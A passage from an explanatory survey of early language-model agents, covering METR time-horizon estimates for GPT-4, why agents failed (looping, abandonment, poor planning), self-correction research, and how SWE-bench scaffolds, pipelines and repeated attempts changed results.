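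The estimates can also change substantially, as when the November GPT-4's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 4. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less, so it can't explain such a large drop. The larger collection of tasks is the more likely cause.

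The original collection also had few tasks of the right length for the early models. The single steps took at most 30 seconds, while most HCAST tasks took more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in this gap, and GPT-4's 5 minutes is just above it. The curve has to span the gap, where the actual success rates drop sharply. GPT-4 could clearly do most tasks lasting a few seconds and few lasting an hour, but the exact task length at which its success rate fell to 50% is much less certain.

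Errors in the human timings probably matter less for these models. METR estimates that about 80% of human attempts took between a third and three times the task's true length. When it tried to correct for this noise, the 50% horizons of models released before late 2025 did not change substantially.

### What a four-minute horizon means

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Agents can also run for a long time without making progress. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by the November GPT-4, and in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Voyager's 160 rounds in Minecraft and the two simulated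 days in Smallville therefore do not imply horizons of hours or days.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for useful work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The difference is often larger in the current estimates, which put GPT-4's 80% horizon at only 37 seconds, enough for little more than single steps. A user can't count on retrying a failed task until it works, because a model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent given tasks close to its horizon always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

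The human times come from people new to each task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. GPT-4 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about this length, and a "five-minute task" may contain only two or three minutes of actual work.

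How long a task takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors and models real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. GPT-4o, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all failed that task in about 30 attempts between them. The test was very small, but it suggests that a company shouldn't use its own experts' working times to predict which tasks an agent could do.

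The horizon can also vary widely with the set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. The November GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on these problems, compared with 8.6 minutes on METR's original tasks. The gap was proportionally smaller for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 17 minutes compared with 29. Some of the difference comes from the time estimates. When METR's contractors tried four of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

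METR's tasks are also less messy than most real work. Each has clear instructions and software that scores the result. Few penalize a single mistake heavily, and none involves cooperating or competing with others. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of similar length, each extra feature lowered average success by about 8 percentage points.

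When Kwa and colleagues applied this method to their own contractors, the human horizon was only about an hour and a half, although the contractors were paid for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early or guess quickly and move on. Still, it is a reason not to treat a person's horizon as unlimited when comparing it with GPT-4's.

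Horizons are much shorter again for work on a graphical screen. METR estimated in 2025 that the leading models' horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. The same formula gives a rough figure for GPT-4, which completed 12.24% of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Students took a median of 112 seconds on these. If every task had that length and the slope were again 0.86, GPT-4's horizon would be

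$$h = 112 \times \left(\frac{0.1224}{0.8776}\right)^{1/0.86} \approx 11 \text{ seconds}$$

METR also lengthens the human times to allow for tasks the students failed, which would raise the result to about 16 seconds. Both figures are crude because they use one median for 369 different tasks and a slope taken from software work. But they suggest that GPT-4 could complete much longer tasks by typing commands than by working through a desktop.

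## Why did these agents fail?

GPT-4 failed most often by repeating something that had already failed. Kwa and colleagues read 31 randomly chosen failed runs by its November 2023 version and 32 by the reasoning model o1, and gave each run one label.

| Label | Meaning | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | For example, running the same command again and again although it gives the same error | 12 | 2 |
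| Premature abandonment | Stopping midway and submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | A wrong inference or calculation at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or tool choice | A plan that could not work, or tools that did not suit it | 4 | 6 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |

If the two agents were equally prone to repetition, a gap this large in o1's favour would appear in about one in 500 such samples. The rise in abandonment is weaker evidence because o1 completed more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues say this may explain why it gave up more often.

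o1 also had a more elaborate scaffold. At each step it wrote six candidate commands, three of which ignored its own plan for the sake of variety, then scored each candidate twice, and the software ran the one with the best average. That gives a model several chances to avoid repeating itself, so o1's training can't take all the credit.

Some runs illustrate these labels. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and couldn't fix it despite many attempts. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet also botched several edits to a file, but then succeeded by rewriting it from scratch. Every model tended to attempt tasks without first checking how to do them. In one task, the agents had been told about a file explaining how to use a programming interface, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error.

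### Compounding error

If every mistake is fatal, even a fairly reliable agent will fail most long tasks. With a chance $p$ of getting each step right, its chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. To have a 50% chance of completing 100 steps, it needs to get each step right 99.3% of the time, which is about one mistake in every 145 steps.

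*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps an agent has an even chance of completing, given its reliability on each step. The answer is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar reasoning in a 2023 talk, with a slide calling autoregressive language models "doomed". The paper draws a more hopeful conclusion, that small gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do.

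Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's results. He assumed a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its 5-minute tasks would complete a quarter of its 10-minute ones. This model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, and Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

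GPT-4's current figures fit a constant risk of failure poorly. Its 50% horizon is 4 minutes, so a constant risk would put its 80% horizon at about 77 seconds, but METR estimates 37 seconds. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a more flexible curve gave every model a failure rate that fell as the task went on.

An agent's failure rate per step can fall across a set of tasks even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 90% reliable on the other half. It would complete 63% of ten-step tasks, 47% of 20-step tasks and 39% of 30-step tasks. If all the tasks carried the same constant risk, 63% at ten steps would imply 39% at 20 and 25% at 30. The overall curve makes the risk seem to fall during a task, although in this example it stays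 constant within each one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data can rule out a risk that rises during a task.

In a controlled experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

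The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored only whether it had correctly updated the previous total. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its text, including a pattern of mistakes. Larger models coped better with long, error-free histories but remained vulnerable to earlier errors.

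This probably explains some of GPT-4's looping, since each failed command gives the model another example to follow. Sinha and colleagues tested newer models, but they also found the effect on ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, where the early agents had struggled.

The formula also assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake, which makes it too pessimistic. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, then

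$$P = \big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four fifths of its mistakes is effectively 99% reliable per step. It completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs. Making a fifth as many mistakes would have the same effect, so learning to repair errors can help as much as learning to avoid them.

### Can a chat model correct itself?

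Shinn and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tried to improve recovery without changing the model's weights. Their method works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task, using ReAct's cycle of thoughts and actions in the household games.
2. An evaluator judges whether the attempt has failed. In ALFWorld this was either a simple rule or a GPT model.
3. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
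4. The scaffold stores the reflection, resets the environment and includes the reflection in the prompt for the next attempt.

Shinn and colleagues report that Reflexion improved on strong baselines by 22% on ALFWorld, 20% on HotpotQA and 11% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems of which it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On ALFWorld, the agent had up to 12 attempts at each of the 134 games, and a game counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A game is easy to reset after a failed attempt, but an agent that has sent the wrong email can't undo it.

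Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains from self-correction disappeared when a model had only its own judgement to rely on. They asked the model a question, told it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again. The table gives GPT-4's scores on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

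| GPT-4's answers | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| After two rounds of self-review | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| Review, stopping once the answer is correct | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

In the last row, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. According to Huang and colleagues, Reflexion's published gains in reasoning also depended on an answer key. Without one, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

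The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA. With one wording of the request, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a percentage point on the two sets they tried, though no wording they tried raised its score. A majority vote among nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model that also used nine answers.

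Reflexion and Huang's results are compatible because the models had different information. Reflexion's agents could see from a household game whether the mug was on the countertop, or from an interpreter that a program had crashed. GPT-4 had no such evidence in Huang's tests, where it could only reread its own work. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and reached a similar conclusion. They found that self-correction works well with reliable outside feedback and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it possible, but they found no study in which prompting alone had achieved it on general tasks.

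Most agents had some feedback, but often less than Voyager's checker got from the character's inventory. Error messages show when a command fails, but not when it runs and gives the wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggled without an easy way to check their work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess was costly.

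Chat models may be better at correcting themselves than Huang's experiments suggest. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the reasoning of open-weight models partway through a problem. The models, including those with no training in long reasoning, often corrected these errors. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself, because the model has a better idea of what should have been there. Still, the result suggests that reasoning training strengthens an existing ability.

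### Could GPT-4 plan?

An agent that repairs its mistakes still needs a workable plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested planning separately from action. GPT-4 wrote a complete plan in advance, and a program checked whether every step was allowed and whether the plan reached the goal.

Most of the problems came from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which the player rearranges coloured blocks into a stack, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. These 600 problems had three to five blocks each. Another 200 involved delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The researchers also disguised Blocksworld by replacing the names of its actions with other words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", or with random strings. The prompt explained all the rules in each case.

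| Problems | GPT-4, one example | GPT-4, no example | GPT-3.5, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 35% | 6% |
| Deliveries | 14% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Blocksworld with random names | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns, since real reasoning should still work when the names in a problem are changed. Their argument is persuasive, but they tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld problems. They gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 produced a valid plan. People would probably have found the renamed version harder too.

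Most agents also had an easier task than writing a whole plan without feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and had the checking program point out its errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the deliveries, usually after three or four rounds, but only 10% of the problems with misleading names. Feedback could thus make up for poor planning in familiar settings. *LLM+P* (2023) avoided the weakness by having the language model translate the problem into a formal language for ordinary planning software to solve.

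Later chat models improved, but unevenly. In Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues' *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the same Blocksworld problems, but no chat model reached 5% when the problems used misleading names. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names, but only 23.6% of a set of harder problems that needed at least 20 steps.

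*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning software, and it solved 231 with random names. None of the models could use tools. Language models can therefore plan, even without familiar names, and the early failures did not reveal a permanent limit. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training in reasoning, though the two models differ in other ways too.

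Poor planning accounts for only 4 of GPT-4's 31 failures in METR's sample. This is consistent with GPT-4's low scores on the puzzles. METR's agents saw the result of each command before choosing the next, so they often needed to plan only one or two steps ahead. Also, a run that got stuck in a loop early never reached the stage where a bad overall plan would have mattered.

### Context, memory and tools

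Some failures came from the software around the model. This is the most likely reason GPT-4 did much better in the household games with AgentBench's simple prompt than inside AutoGPT.

When the context window was short, a scaffold could delete the record of a failed command to save space, leaving the model with no information that the command had failed. The verifier experiment also needed space for earlier plans and feedback, so Valmeekam and colleagues ran it with GPT-4, which had a larger window.

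A longer context window would prevent loops caused by forgetting, but it would also leave more failed attempts for the model to copy. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the harm from past errors. Removing them was safe in their experiment because the model needed only the current total, but an agent repairing a program may need to know which fixes it has tried. Reflexion is a compromise that keeps a short written lesson for the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues found that this helped in ALFWorld when an early mistake in a long run was easy to identify.

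Extra text can also lower a model's accuracy long before the context window is full. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause, although for one model they added only 144 tokens. So a bigger window doesn't guarantee that a model will use everything in it well.

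Failures caused by poor tools are harder to distinguish from failures caused by using tools poorly. One ARC Evals agent had a faulty browser, but it still failed after an overseer compensated for the fault. In METR's tests, GPT-4o had a good way to write files, but in one run it wrote a program by issuing a separate command for every line.

### What agentic training could cure

Agentic training changes the model, so it can't restore text that the scaffold has deleted or repair a faulty browser. But it might teach the model to work around such problems, for instance by saving important facts to a file before the scaffold deletes them. A run that lost those facts would be less likely to succeed and earn a reward.

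Looping looks like the easiest of the common failures to fix. Unlike preference training, training on whole runs gives a model practice in responding to the results of its own actions, and an agent that repeats one error until it runs out of steps gets no reward. Research on reasoning training offers some support for this. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. But the software also removed their earlier reasoning from the text, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh.

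Rewarding only correct results should also discourage agents from submitting unchecked answers, provided that the reward is accurate. It should encourage them to read the instructions before guessing, if guessing wastes steps or causes failures. Training agents to judge their work without outside feedback is harder, because developers need a way to tell good runs from bad ones, and they may not have one when the agent has no reliable test of its answer.

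Even a little training on examples improved planning. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions, after which it solved 122 of 600 problems, up from 6. They considered this a limited effect, since the model still failed about four fifths of the problems. But it was a twentyfold increase, and it came from training on complete plans rather than on interaction with an environment. They tested the fine-tuned model only on more Blocksworld problems, so the result doesn't show whether it had learned to plan or only to solve Blocksworld.

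## How much more could better scaffolds draw from the same models?

Developers can reduce such failures through agentic training, or they can leave the model's weights unchanged and give it better prompts, better tools and more attempts, which researchers call elicitation. The best evidence of what elicitation can achieve comes from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, because many teams tried different scaffolds on the same few models. On one version of the test, GPT-4 Turbo solved under 3% of problems when it had to answer in a single reply and 18% with a carefully designed scaffold. More than half of that rise came from giving the model a command line.

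### SWE-bench and its first scores

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with new tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 problems.

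For each problem, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. Software applies the patch and runs the project's tests. All of them must pass, including a median of 51 that check whether older features still work. The average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, while the average human fix changed 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

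In the first tests, a keyword search picked out some files and the model wrote a patch in one reply, without acting as an agent. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems, and GPT-4 Turbo, which Jimenez and colleagues added later, solved 1.31%. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches were in a form that the software could apply. When the researchers supplied the files that the human fix had changed, Claude 2 solved 4.8%, and hiding the irrelevant parts of those files raised this to 5.9%.

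Later results use three versions of the test:

| Version | Problems | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,294 | Everything that passed the filters |
| Lite | 300 | More self-contained problems, mainly bug fixes |
| Verified (August 2024) | 500 | Problems that human annotators had checked for fairness |

Scores on different versions of SWE-bench are not comparable. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, double its earlier score, although the model had not improved. Most Verified problems are also short. The annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

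### SWE-agent's interface

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept ReAct's cycle of thoughts and actions but redesigned the commands. An ordinary Linux command line is awkward for a language model. To change a few lines of a file, the model has to rewrite the whole file or use a search-and-replace command that gives no sign of whether it worked. SWE-agent replaced these methods with simpler tools:

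- Search commands return a short list of matches. If there are more than 50, the model gets a suggestion to narrow the search instead.
- A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time.
- An editing command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the result. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file.
- The scaffold shortens all but the five most recent results to one line each.

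The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo did on Lite. Costs are averages for the problems it solved.

| Set-up | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reply after a keyword search | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Linux command line | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Linux command line, with a worked example in the prompt | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, with a worked example in the prompt | 18.00% | $1.67 |

On the full test, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and 10.46% with Claude 3 Opus, although Yang and colleagues had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo. They reported an advantage of 10.7 percentage points over the plain command line, but only SWE-agent had a worked example in that comparison. When both agents had one, the advantage was 7 points.

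Removing the editing command cut the Lite score from 18.0% to 10.3%, and removing only the syntax checker cut it to 15.0%. A different search tool that showed matches one at a time led to a lower score (12.0%) than no special search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or context. With 300 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

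The syntax checker only partly succeeded in stopping one bad edit from leading to another. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in about half of its runs on the full test. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Long series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of unsolved Lite problems. But in about half of the unsolved problems, the model produced a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which a better editor can't prevent. Yang and colleagues doubted that more time would help much, since successful runs were usually short.

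Two months earlier, Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* had reported that its commercial product, Devin, solved 13.86% of a random quarter of the full test. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so this score is indistinguishable from SWE-agent's. The Decoder pointed out that Cognition had disclosed little about Devin's design or which models it used. Cognition may have trained a model for the job, so Devin's score can't show how much a scaffold adds to a chat model.

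### Agentless, a fixed pipeline

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether repairing software required an agent at all. In their system, the model never chooses what to do next. The software takes it through the same steps for every problem:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and names the most suspicious ones. A search by meaning suggests others.
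2. It sees an outline of those files and selects the relevant functions, then reads their code and picks the places to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
3. It writes ten patches for each of the four sets of places, or 40 in total.
4. It writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the bug. The software runs them on the original code, discards those that don't reproduce it, and keeps the most common version.
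5. The software selects the patches that break the fewest existing tests, and among these prefers any that pass the new test. It submits the patch that occurs most often.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model and cost $2.53. Xia and colleagues also list results for other scaffolds:

| Scaffold | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4o |
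|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| AutoCodeRover (second version with GPT-4o) | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Moatless Tools | not listed | 24.7% |
| CodeR (code not released) | 28.3% | not listed |
| Agentless | not tested | 32.0% |
| MentatBot (code not released) | not listed | 38.0% |

SWE-agent scored barely higher with the newer model, while GPT-4o scored twice as high with the best scaffold as with the worst. Agentless's lead over SWE-agent came partly from testing its patches. When it chose among the 40 patches by majority vote alone, it solved 25.7% of the problems. Checking the patches against existing tests raised this to 27.0%, and adding new tests written by GPT-4o raised it to 32.0%.

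GPT-4o could therefore find and fix many bugs that it failed to fix as an agent. In those cases it had the programming knowledge but lacked the ability to organize its own work, which the pipeline did for it. Agentless is therefore poor evidence of autonomy, since people had worked out in advance how to fix a bug, and the same five steps would be useless for booking a flight. Xia and colleagues also found that the leading commercial agents did better than Agentless when the issue gave no clue about where the bug was, which is when an agent's freedom to explore should matter most.

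The ranking does not seem to depend on Lite's flaws. Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of its issues contained the exact solution and another 10% lacked necessary information. After they removed these issues and those with misleading suggestions, Agentless solved 33.7% of the remaining 249. On Verified it solved 38.8%, while SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 23.2%.

### Repeated attempts

A much simpler method produced the largest gain. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Moatless Tools to run an open-weight chat model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 250 times on each Lite problem, starting from scratch each time. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 43%.

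The measure here is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model makes $N$ attempts at a problem and $C$ succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. A model that succeeds in 5 of 250 attempts would usually fail on its first try, but ten attempts would include a success 18.6% of the time.

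Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, $c$, often roughly follows

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

Fitting this formula to the first and last SWE-bench figures gives $a = -1.84$ and $b = -0.21$. It predicts 27% for five attempts, while the measured figure is 29.6%. If the pattern continued, 1,000 attempts would solve about 65%, so each further gain requires many more attempts than the last.

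The 56% also depends on always choosing a correct attempt. Brown and colleagues did this with the benchmark's own tests, which developers wrote along with the fix. A programmer with a new bug report doesn't have those tests yet. Agentless generated 40 patches for each problem. At least one was correct for 42% of the Lite problems, but it submitted a correct one for only 32%. The tests it generated were often wrong. It produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 problems, but only 94 of these tests passed once Xia and colleagues had applied the developers' fix.

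Choosing the right answer is harder still without tests. On a set of maths problems, the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a model trained to score them, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A majority vote can't find a right answer that the model gives only once in a thousand attempts.

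Tests can also let a wrong answer through. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same patch, so a model with 250 attempts has many chances to pass with a wrong one. Leaving out these problems made little difference to their results. Maths answers are easier to guess. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, solved 0.27% of the maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, but neither it nor any larger Pythia model solved any competitive programming problems. Brown and colleagues think the models had seen too little code. Extra attempts help only with problems that a model can already solve occasionally.

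### Elaborate agents and simple retries

Since extra attempts help so much, a complicated agent should be compared with a simple one that gets the same budget. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made this comparison in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) on HumanEval, the short programming problems used to test Reflexion. They tested Reflexion, LDB, which debugs programs, and LATS, which searches through possible ones. The simple alternative was to run GPT-4's program on the examples given in the problem and ask GPT-4 again if it failed, up to five times. One version made the model's output more random with each try.

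None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than this last version. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had not shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused their gains, because they had not tested simple retries.

They added that such techniques might still be useful on harder problems such as those in SWE-bench. SWE-agent offers some support for this, as it solved 64% more problems than the plain command line and cost only 14% more per solved problem. But some of the other scaffolds look less impressive when cost is considered. A Moatless run with GPT-4o cost about $0.14, so a user could have bought five for the price of one Agentless run, or 18 for the price of one SWE-agent run. Whether five Moatless runs would beat Agentless depends mainly on how well the user could pick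 the best of the five.

### How large were the gains overall?

Safety researchers need to know how much more capability better elicitation could draw from a model, because the model may be more dangerous than it appears in its first test. In its guidelines for such tests, METR (2024) recommends estimating what a model could do after plausible improvements, partly because someone may later fine-tune it or prompt it differently.

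Estimates of the size of these gains differ widely. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a model would need to match the improvement from the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on a given test as much as five times the training computation would. Most of the techniques the paper reviews had a gain above 5, and some had more than 20.

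These figures don't show what scaffolds alone can do. "Without expensive retraining" still allows inexpensive retraining, and several of the techniques fine-tune a model to use tools or a web browser. Among the methods that don't change the weights, adding solved examples to the prompt gave a gain of over 26 on one set of language tests, and asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of over 9 on many tests. Both methods improve single answers. The only figure for agents is a gain of over 10 for LATS on HumanEval, but Kapoor and colleagues later found that LATS did no better on that test than simple retries. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any individual estimate.

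METR (2024) measured the effect on GPT-4. Its 195 tasks included building small web servers, repairing faulty computers and answering GAIA questions. METR had not used any of them while developing its agents. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Scaffold | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simple loop with Python and a command line | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Same | 30% ± 6 |
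| GPT-4, June 2023 | More tools, better prompts and a trained scorer | 38% ± 6 |

In the last set-up, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model chose the best. The second model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. This goes beyond ordinary scaffolding, but the improvement over the simple loop was still not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training of the base model had produced an improvement three times as large. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the base model's 5% result is probably too low. AutoGPT and a ready-made ReAct agent did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model.

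METR's improvement looks much smaller than SWE-agent's because METR started from a working agent. SWE-agent's larger gain was measured against the SWE-bench baseline, in which a model had to write a patch without exploring the code. Compared with an agent that used only the plain command line, SWE-agent gained 7 points, close to METR's 8.

METR's time-horizon formula can roughly convert such gains into the length of task an agent can complete. With a slope of 0.86, multiplying the odds of success by $m$ multiplies the horizon by $m^{1/0.86}$. SWE-agent multiplied the odds by 1.78 compared with the command line, and METR's best scaffold multiplied them by 1.43 compared with its simple loop. Applied to GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes, these gains would give horizons of about 8 and 6 minutes. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's rise from 15.9% to 56% would multiply the horizon by about 9, but that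 rise required 250 attempts and a perfect checker. These estimates are crude because they apply a slope from one set of tasks to others.

### Was the skill there but hidden?

These results bear on a dispute about what the early models lacked. One view is that GPT-4 already had most of the skills of a good agent, and that people had not found the way to bring them out. The other is that it had never learned those skills, so no scaffold could have supplied them. The two views predict different things:

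| What someone tries | If the skill was hidden | If the skill was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | Scores keep rising | Gains soon run out |
| Many attempts | Some succeed even on hard tasks | Nearly all fail |
| A little fine-tuning | Large gains, including on new kinds of task | Small gains, or gains only on the kind of task trained |

People who think chat models lacked agentic skill point to step-by-step reasoning, which a short request could bring out of earlier models. No equally simple prompt made a chat model into a reliable agent. The usual reply is that prompts brought out only short reasoning, and that much longer and more effective reasoning came later through training, sometimes on only a thousand or so examples. A little training can thus bring out a skill that no prompt can. However, those examples came from models already trained to reason, so the models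 trained on them may have learned something new.

There is experimental evidence for both views. DeepSeek's 250 attempts show that a chat model could produce working fixes for many problems it usually failed, which favours the hidden-skill view. METR put a lot of work into GPT-4 for a small gain, which favours the other view. Fine-tuning has given mixed results. PaLM models improved greatly at ReAct after training on 3,000 trajectories, but only on the kind of question they had practised. Jimenez and colleagues trained two versions of Code Llama on about 10,000 issues and their patches, and both solved 0.70% of the full SWE-bench. But that training taught the models to write a patch in one reply and gave them no practice at exploring a project.

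Given GPT-4o's results with Agentless, the most plausible reading is that the models had the individual skills but couldn't reliably combine them. Whether a model has a skill that works once in fifty attempts is partly a matter of definition, but an agent that acts without a checker needs the skill to work nearly every time.

### Why GPT-4's limit is now hard to find

The obvious way to settle this is to run the original models in today's best scaffolds. But some versions of GPT-4 are no longer available, and the rest soon won't be. According to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company shut down API access to the first release of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. A list in the thread gives the same date for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which SWE-agent used. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the last GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o for shutdown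 on 23 October 2026. Two later versions of GPT-4o were still available in July.

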